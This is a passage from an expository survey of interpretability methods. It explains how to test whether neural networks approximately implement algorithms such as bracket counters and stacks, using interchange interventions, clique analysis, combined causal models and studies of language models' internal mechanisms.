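If this is at most α, the counter is an approximate abstraction of the network to within α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

Judging by the worst case is strict, since one bad string can determine the result. When the inputs have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues instead average the error over them, or calculate the probability that it reaches some serious size. They still use the intervention with the largest error, but they also allow averaging over the different ways of carrying it out. For example, one could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will rarely do that, so that way should get little weight in the average. Similarly, many hidden states can count as depth 2, and an interchange test weights them by how often they occur among the source strings.

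A network might count perfectly except that it treats "()((" as having depth 4 instead of 2. In the eight-bracket example, "()((" supplies the new depth in 36 of the 216 swaps, and the verdict is wrong in 24 of those 36.

| Measure | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Average over all swaps (100% minus IIA) | 24 of 216, or 11% |
| Average for the worst depth, which is 2 | 24 of 108, or 22% |
| Worst single swap | 100% |

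The average over all swaps understates the fault because it includes swaps of other depths. The 22% figure is more useful for controlling the network by setting its depth to 2, but a guarantee must rest on the worst case.

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose d, because different researchers care about different variables. For brackets, the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a network's final depth is off by one on half of all strings. If d is the difference between depths, the network's average error is only 0.5. But it wrongly rejects about half of the balanced strings, because any final depth other than 0 leads to rejection.

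### The largest set of inputs on which the match is exact

Another approach keeps the exact standard and measures how many inputs meet it. In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues introduced a method that draws a graph with a point for each input and joins two points if swaps between those inputs give the algorithm's answer in both directions. They then look for the largest clique, a group in which every point is joined to every other. Within that group, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

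For the network that misjudges "()((", the largest clique contains the 30 of the 36 strings that do not begin that way. The clique therefore shows where the fault lies, whereas the IIA of 89% does not show whether the failures have anything in common. If the failures were scattered at random in a sample of 1,000 inputs, and nine swaps in ten worked (an IIA of 90%), the largest clique would contain only about 40 inputs, or 4%, because swaps must work in both directions for every pair in a clique.

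Geiger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of English sentences made from templates, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The algorithm that labels these pairs works up a tree, comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. BERT labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, and an LSTM labelled 46.3% correctly. For each variable in the tree, the researchers tried dozens of locations in the network. They used 1,000 examples per variable, which gave a million ordered pairs for swaps. They considered only examples that the network labelled correctly, and counted a clique only if at least one of its swaps was impactful.

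| Variable | Largest clique, BERT | Largest clique, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Relation between the negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Relation between the objects' adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Relation between the subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Across all 13 variables, the cliques ranged from 5.5% to 38.3% for BERT and from 0.4% to 2.5% for the LSTM. Geiger and colleagues tested each variable in a separate model, so the results support claims about single variables but don't show that BERT ran the whole tree on any set of examples.

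The rule about impactful swaps is necessary. In the eight-bracket example, 18 of the 36 strings have depth 2 after the first half. Swaps among them should never change the verdict, so without the rule, a part of the network that does nothing would get a clique of 50%. Requiring one impactful swap excludes that case, but the requirement is weak, since all the other swaps in a large clique might be ones where nothing should change. It is some reassurance that the LSTM has no cliques of several hundred examples, since one would expect it to have some if such swaps alone could produce them under this rule.

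Geiger and colleagues also compared the best variable with 22 alternatives that combined slightly different sets of words. All the alternatives had smaller cliques, from 8.8% to 37.2%. The closest one, which added the subject noun from the first sentence, had a clique smaller by 11 examples in 1,000, a slim margin for preferring one algorithm to another.

These are early results from one BERT model, so the clique sizes don't show what newer language models do. The study predates distributed alignment search and could match variables only with whole hidden states. A search through rotations might have found larger cliques. A clique's members are also selected after the test, and a list of 383 examples doesn't show whether the next one belongs. To make a claim about new inputs, a researcher would have to describe what the members have in common, with a description like "strings that do not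 begin with '()(('", and then test new examples that fit it. If the excluded inputs also have something in common, the network may be using a different strategy on them.

### Small errors over many steps

A network that matches an algorithm at nearly every step can still often depart from it somewhere in a long string. Suppose a network has a 98% chance of matching the counter each time it updates its depth count. The chance that it matches at every step is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, over 20 brackets, 36% over 50, and 13% over 100. To match the counter across all 50 brackets 95% of the time, the network would need to match it at about 99.9% of steps.

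The 67% assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. An average of 98% per step is also compatible with other results.

| How the errors fall | Strings of 20 brackets with every step right |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same string | 60% |
| Independently | 67% |
| All in the same few strings | 98% |

Two errors can cancel, but if each error is equally likely to raise or lower the depth by one, this increases the chance of a correct final depth only from 67% to 69%. If a network instead recomputes each depth from the symbols, an error at one position doesn't carry over to the next. If it gets each depth right 98% of the time, the twentieth depth is still right 98% of the time, though the chance that all twenty are right remains 67% if the errors are independent.

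Only some errors in a chart affect the result. If each branching rule in a grammar has two symbols on its right-hand side, a tree over 20 symbols contains 19 phrases of two or more symbols, while the chart has 190 cells for spans of that length. If each cell is right 98% of the time, about four will be wrong for a typical string. If errors are independent, the 19 cells that a given tree needs will all be right 68% of the time. An error in the other 171 cells may be harmless, unless a false entry there completes a tree for a string that has none.

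Small errors can also compound in a swap test that requires a long run of correct outputs. This may be one reason why swaps of large counts failed more often in some of Grant and colleagues' networks. If each response were right 98% of the time, swapping in a 3 would succeed about 94% of the time and swapping in an 18 about 70%, even if the network represented both numbers equally precisely. If runs to the same number without a swap end at the right place, the steps are reliable and the problem lies in the swapped state.

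### A counter, or a counter with an exception

A messier algorithm computes the depth after the first half, but writes 4 if the first half is "()((". It reproduces every error of the network that misjudges "()((", and its IIA is 100%. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, such a network implements the messier algorithm and not the simple one.

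"It exactly runs a counter with one exception" and "it approximately runs a counter" can describe the same facts. Beckers and colleagues prove that if one algorithm is an exact abstraction of a system, and a second algorithm's predictions always stay within α of the first's, then the second is an approximate abstraction of the system to within α. But if we approximate the network's hidden states before translating them into depths, a small error can become a large one, because two states that lie close together may stand for different depths. Beckers and colleagues also show that some approximate abstractions can't be split into an exact part and an approximate part.

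The dispute is over which description explains the network better. The messier one is more accurate. Geiger and colleagues consider several reasons for preferring the simpler one, without fully committing to any. Simple algorithms may predict more. The counter applies to strings of any length, whereas the exception for eight brackets doesn't specify what the network does with "()(((" at the start of a string of ten. The ideal gas law has a similar advantage. Beckers and colleagues point out that it is inaccurate for real gases yet extremely useful for understanding and controlling them. Its users can also state the conditions under which it applies, such as equilibrium.

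Another reason is that the larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer as an error, moving the network towards the simple algorithm. One could test this by training the bracket network further and checking whether the exception disappears. This reason applies only to systems that are still learning, because a network has no such tendency once its weights stop changing.

The remaining reason concerns representation. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the property. After "()((", the network is in the state it normally has at depth 4. If the network runs a counter, this state misrepresents the depth, which explains why the network later accepts "()(())))". If it runs the messier algorithm, the state correctly represents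 "depth 4, or else this particular first half". Any error can be reinterpreted as correct in this way, so anyone who always chooses the most accurate algorithm will never find a misrepresentation. On many accounts, a state that cannot misrepresent anything does not represent anything either.

This argument supports the simple algorithm only for people who want to speak of misrepresentation. It shows that they must sometimes prefer a less accurate description, but not that they are right to speak of misrepresentation at all. A researcher could describe the network's causes and effects without saying what any state represents, and could still call the answer to "()(())))" a mistake, because the string is unbalanced whatever the network does. For that researcher, the case for the counter would have to rest on prediction.

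### When calling an error a slip protects a false hypothesis

Linguists idealise in a similar way. They distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what they manage to say or understand on a particular occasion. English grammar allows "The key the guest the porter knew lost turned up", but most people lose track of it. A linguist who attributes this to limited memory has independent evidence, because people's memory is also limited in tasks that don't involve language, and readers can usually work the sentence out with a pencil and enough time.

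A network's memory is hard to separate from its procedure because the same weights determine both, but interventions can sometimes separate them. Suppose a network misjudges strings that begin with "()((". We can replace its state after those brackets with its state after "(()(", which also has depth 2. If the verdict is then right for every second half, the later steps follow the counter and the fault lies in how the network computes that one depth, which is good evidence that the error is a slip. If the verdict stays wrong, the counter hypothesis fails at more than one step.

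Geiger and colleagues are less forgiving than many linguists when a system fails on new kinds of input. If a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way, but fails when arrows replace some of the pictures, they would conclude that the original test had not measured the relevant competence and that the child's internal state represents sameness at best within a limited domain. They would not attribute the failure to the arrows and still credit the child with the general algorithm.

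A hypothesis about which algorithm a network implements can be false even if it predicts the network's output with a low error rate. Suppose a network runs two counters, one for round brackets and one for square, and someone claims that it runs a stack. Of the 65,536 strings of eight brackets of two types, a stack accepts 224, and the two counters accept those 224 plus another 364. On a test of every string, the network therefore gives the same answer as a stack 99.4% of the time. The 364 errors are systematic, since all of them are strings in which brackets cross, such as "([)]" with further pairs added. If we test only the 588 strings that the counters accept, the network's answer differs from the stack's on 62% of them.

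In this case, calling the errors "slips" means keeping the false hypothesis that the network uses a stack, even though a similarly simple algorithm using counters predicts every error in advance. The stack hypothesis requires 364 exceptions for strings of eight brackets and more for strings of ten, while the counter hypothesis requires none. Swapping the network's whole state after "[(" for its state after "([" would show which algorithm it uses.

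Some errors are evidence that a network approximately implements the idealised algorithm. The networks that Friedman and colleagues studied sometimes attended to a bracket two levels from the correct depth, as an imprecise search by depth would. The hypothesis that the networks search by depth therefore explains both where the error arises and what form it takes.

The transformers that Khalighinejad and colleagues trained on random grammars did worse as ambiguity rose, although CKY is designed to handle ambiguity. One could still describe these networks as CKY parsers that make more errors when there are more trees to compare. To justify that description, someone would have to find the chart in the network, identify which cells are wrong, and show that correcting them restores the right tree.

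## Networks that combine several strategies

A network that matches a stack on only some strings may be combining a stack with another procedure, rather than running a stack badly. It may use the stack on most strings and the other procedure on the rest, or run both on every string and add the results. Training rewards correct outputs however the network produces them, so a network can learn several procedures for one task. For example, Parley's networks first learned to predict from the last two visible symbols, and may have kept that strategy after they learned to use whole phrases.

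Suppose a network has two mechanisms for choosing the next closing bracket. Mechanism A keeps a stack. Mechanism B remembers only the latest opening bracket, which gives the right answer until that bracket closes. The network could combine them in four ways:

- It could switch, using A on shallow strings and B on deep ones.
- It could let them vote, so that both add to the score of each possible bracket and the highest total wins.
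- It could keep B as a fallback that takes over only when A fails.
- It could contain B without using it, so that a probe finds B's answer but nothing later in the network depends on it.

We can begin to tell these apart by removing each mechanism alone, and both together, on strings where both give the correct answer. The margin in the table is the score of the correct bracket minus the score of the highest-scoring incorrect one.

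| Arrangement | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, on a string that A handles | fails | no change | fails |
| Switch, on a string that B handles | no change | fails | fails |
| Vote | smaller margin | smaller margin | fails |
| A, with B as a fallback | no change | no change | fails |
| A, with B unused | fails | no change | fails |

The first and last rows are identical, so the experimenter has to try many kinds of string. Removing a mechanism that the network switches to affects the strings that mechanism handles, but removing an unused mechanism has no effect on any string.

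In the fallback case, an experimenter who removes one mechanism at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Philosophers of causation have studied the same problem. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes overdetermination, as when two fatal shots hit at once, from preemption, in which one sufficient cause stops another from acting. In both cases, removing either cause leaves the outcome unchanged. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies preemption in language models, where some "backup" attention heads affect the output only after other heads are removed. It suggests ablating the components already found and checking whether new ones begin to matter.

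Swapping internal states between inputs can show whether mechanism B is only a fallback for mechanism A or the two combine in a weighted vote. Suppose both favour "]", and we replace A's state with its state from a string that requires ")". If B is only a fallback, the output changes to ")". If they vote, A now favours ")" while B still favours "]", and the margin between the two brackets shows how much weight each mechanism has. Replacing only B's state should change nothing if B is a fallback or unused.

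Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, damage a single component in a normal run and, separately, restore a single component in a damaged run. If either of two components is sufficient, damaging one has no effect but restoring one does. If both are necessary, damaging one has an effect but restoring one does not. If their contributions add up, both interventions have an effect. In GPT-2 small, interchangeable connections almost always came from components with the same function, while jointly necessary ones usually came from components with different functions. So when removing either of two parts makes a network fail, the parts are probably steps in one strategy rather than two separate strategies.

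### What one average hides

Suppose 80% of the test strings are shallow and 20% are deep, and each swap pairs two strings of the same kind. The stack hypothesis predicts every shallow swap correctly but only 40% of the deep ones. The IIA is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 40% = 88%. The IIA would also be 88% for a network where the hypothesis mispredicts 12% of swaps at every depth.

| Network | Shallow | Deep | IIA, 80% shallow | IIA, 50% shallow |
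|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack on shallow strings only | 100% | 40% | 88% | 70% |
| Same failure rate everywhere | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The average predicts performance on a new mixture of strings only for the second network. The 40% also doesn't show that the first network sometimes runs a stack on deep strings, because remembering only the latest opening bracket often gives the same answer as a stack.

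Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that a circuit can have a good faithfulness score even when a real model uses two mechanisms for the task. A circuit is a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with the circuit ablated. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition and on retrieving which object is in which box.

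| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Retrieval only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task hardly works on the other task's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 98% were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it appears to combine the two mechanisms.

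The researchers then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit worked on both variants, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In the remaining seven, neither did, which is the clearest evidence that a model handles one task in more than one way.

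### Swaps between inputs handled differently

Scoring shallow and deep strings separately solves the problem of averaging over both, but it leaves out swaps between the two groups. If 80% of strings are shallow and we pair strings at random, 32% of swaps will combine a shallow string with a deep one.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network uses a stack up to depth three and stores only the latest opening bracket beyond that. We copy the state from a run on the source string "[[[(", which has depth four, into a run on the base string "([". Under the hypothesis, the copied state contains a single round bracket and no stack. If this state also determines which strategy the network uses, the network should treat the base as a deep string and produce ")" repeatedly. If the base string determines the strategy instead, the network will apply stack operations to a state with no stack, and the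 hypothesis doesn't predict the result.

We can't test the hypothesis until it includes the switch as a variable, with a location and a rule for setting it. Then we can test the switch as well. If the network stores the latest opening bracket for every string, changing only the switch while it processes "([" should change its answers from "]" and then ")" to "]" both times.

### Combining causal models

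Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the assignment of inputs to models part of the hypothesis. Their combined model contains the variables of several simpler models and assigns each input to one of those models. The assigned model's variables take their usual values, and the other models' variables take a null value, which marks them as inactive. In the bracket example, the stack would be null on every deep string.

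One of the simpler models is trivial. It maps inputs to outputs without specifying the steps between, so it fits any network that solves the task. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs assigned to the other models, and its faithfulness is its IIA. Faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero when the trivial model handles every input, while using one algorithm for every input gives full strength but usually lowers the IIA.

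Like the largest-subset method, the procedure for assigning inputs starts with swaps between every pair of inputs, but it runs them for each model. The researchers choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each model, the procedure ranks inputs by how well their swaps work and adds them to a group in that order, stopping before the group's IIA drops below the minimum. It assigns the largest group to its model, then repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no model can handle go to the trivial model. With a minimum of 100%, each group is a clique, but several groups together can cover more inputs than one.

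Pîslar and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They used distributed alignment search to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total fitted. In between, every causal model except the trivial one fitted only partly. X + Y fitted better than the other pair sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has already processed X when it reaches Y. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

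The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a minimum IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than half the inputs. One combination of models covered 48 inputs (75%), and another covered 56 (88%). With a minimum of 80%, single models covered all 64 inputs.

Combinations were bound to do at least as well as single models, because the procedure starts with the largest group for a single model and can only add to it. The finding is how much they added. It is also unclear whether the network switched strategies, since "X and Y are still separate" and "X and Y have been added" describe two stages of the same calculation. The network might follow the same steps for every input but reach the sum in an earlier layer for some. Following each group of inputs through the layers would help distinguish a difference in strategy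 from a difference in timing.

The procedure also scores each model only on swaps between inputs in its own group. If two models each get half the inputs, about half of all possible swaps are between groups and do not affect the score. The combined model therefore records which inputs behave alike, but these scores do not test how the network chooses between strategies.

### A theory or a list of cases

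With enough models, a combination can fit any network. One could write a separate model for each of the 64 logical expressions and match the network perfectly, without learning how it handles a 65th. Even with only two models and the trivial one, there are 3⁶⁴ (about 3.4 × 10³⁰) ways to assign the expressions to models, so a good fit needs further support.

Switching between strategies is not itself a problem, because ordinary programs often do different things in different cases. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and sums all three directly when X is larger. This short rule covers all 1,000 inputs. But their assignment procedure returns only lists of inputs, so an experimenter still has to find a rule for which inputs belong on each list and test it on new inputs, as with a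 single clique.

Finding an internal state that switches the network between strategies would be stronger evidence than such a rule. If changing that one state makes the network treat a shallow string as a deep one, the division into cases is part of how the network works and not just how the researcher describes it.

Rai, Geva and Yao grouped examples by which connections mattered for each, looked for a circuit in each group, and compared the results with those from random groups. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had worked on the other variant, their grouping mostly kept the variants apart. In four of the seven, the new circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Random groups also produced some separation in two of the seven. In the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so some of the apparent differences may come simply from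 splitting the data.

### Mechanisms that act together

Some networks mix strategies without switching sharply between them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models retrieve facts from a list of who loves what. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is what Ann loves.

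The researchers copied the state at the end of the second prompt into the run on the first. The answer is "tea" without a swap. After the swap, it should be "jam" if the mechanism behind it stores the position of the relevant pair, since Ann came second in the source and Joe comes second in the base. It should be "ale" if the mechanism stores the name, and "pie" if it stores a pointer to the answer. Because these words differ, a single swap shows which mechanism determines the answer.

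In Gemma-2-2b, with 20 pairs, the position mechanism dominated near the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that adds up the three contributions, with weights that depend on position. On held-out data, its predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. The combined model has to learn its weights from the network, but it is much more than a list of cases, because one formula covers 8,000 combinations of the three positions the mechanisms can point to.

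### Outvoted on closing brackets

Voting can also explain why a network fails at a task that part of it can do. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on unfinished lines of code, such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. The models can write up to four closing brackets as a single token, the unit in which they produce text. They always succeeded when the line needed one or two brackets, but most did badly on three and four. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% on lines that needed four.

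The researchers converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward neuron directly into scores for the four possible answers. They called a component's mechanism sound if it favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time for more than one number of brackets. Most of the accurate heads were accurate for only one number of brackets.

| Model | Attention heads | Accurate for one number | For two | For three | For all four |
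|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

One head in CodeLlama was almost 100% accurate for all four numbers, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most components raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one.

Suppose a sound head adds 2 points to the score for four brackets, while three faulty heads each add 1 point to the score for three brackets. The network gives the wrong answer, by 3 points to 2. Doubling the sound head's output raises the score for four brackets to 4 points, so the network answers correctly.

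Rai and colleagues did this with the real models. They ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every number of brackets. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to around 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached around 100% on every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small on four, which the researchers could not explain. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On a standard coding test, CodeLlama fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama2-7b rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

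Because the same heads helped with all four numbers, they can't simply have been boosting one answer. The choice of heads also mattered, since in the smaller models, strengthening heads that a standard circuit search had identified as important for the task often failed to help. In Pythia, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy to around 100%, so the model had more than one sufficient source of the right answer.

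The experiments show that some models contain parts that favour the right answer even when the whole model gets it wrong, but not that those parts run a counter or a stack. For each number of brackets, the 150 test prompts differed only in a three-digit number, so a head had to distinguish just four patterns and could have done so by the length of the line. A line such as "print(str(12) + str(34" would be a better test, because it opens three brackets but needs only two more closing ones. The researchers also judged components by their direct effect on the output and did not swap depths between prompts.

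Even if a sound head did run a counter, "errs" would be misleading for a model that fails on every line with four brackets, because the failure is the regular result of adding up its components' contributions. It is more accurate to say that the model contains a mechanism that gives the right answer, but other mechanisms override it. Changing the weights makes a different network, in which the sound mechanism determines the output. This assumes that the contributions add up, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that some components might instead suppress others.

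### Structure and shallow cues in English

Sentences give a network many cues that usually agree with the grammar. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that can mislead a reader. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the thing that was signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next.

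They examined Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Pythia, some influential features responded to grammatical roles, such as subjects, objects or the ends of clauses, and others responded to single words. One was active only on "the" and affected the choice between the readings, even though "the" fits both.

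To test the grammatical features, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at the last noun, and moved the end of the clause to the verb. Pythia's preference changed from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses structural information, but the features they identified don't explain the whole preference. For sentences like the one about the politician, 65 features gave a faithfulness score of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, which suggests that the omitted features counteract these 65. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", 155 features scored only 0.20.

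Features for both readings were active at once, and on average more than half of each kind were active. A chart parser also keeps several analyses, but Hanna and Mueller's intervention does not show that the network has a chart. They strengthened one reading while removing the other, so the result doesn't show whether removal alone would have been enough for the second reading to prevail.

Whether a network uses a mechanism can depend on the task. Gemma answered questions about the meaning of such sentences correctly 83.3% of the time for one type and 70.9% for the other. Yet almost none of the features behind its choice of the next word were also behind its answers (the overlap was 0% and 0.2%). Changing the grammatical features that controlled the next word also made little difference to the answers.

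Subject-verb agreement is another test, because a nearby noun can compete with the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not the closer noun "cabinet". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models make more errors when such a noun intervenes, and suggests that they may rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule. We can't tell from errors alone how much the competing noun contributes.

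*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested this by replacing the hidden state at the competing noun with the state from a matched control prompt. The effect was small throughout training, at 0.020 early on and 0.022 at the end, but the final interval of 0.017 to 0.028 excludes zero, so the competing noun still slightly influenced the trained model. The swap may understate this influence if information about the noun had already reached other positions. In Sharma and colleagues' much smaller networks, the verb form depended mainly on attention to the subject.

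Another way to separate the cues is to break the usual word order. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which studies six models with up to 32 billion parameters, includes prompts such as "There key near the boxes". The subject is not in its normal place in these prompts, so a network that relies on typical positions should do worse than one that identifies the subject. One could also switch the subject, the competing noun, or both between singular and plural. If the network follows only the subject, changing the other noun should leave the margin between "is" and "are" unchanged. If it combines evidence from both nouns, each switch should shift the margin, even when the predicted verb stays the same.
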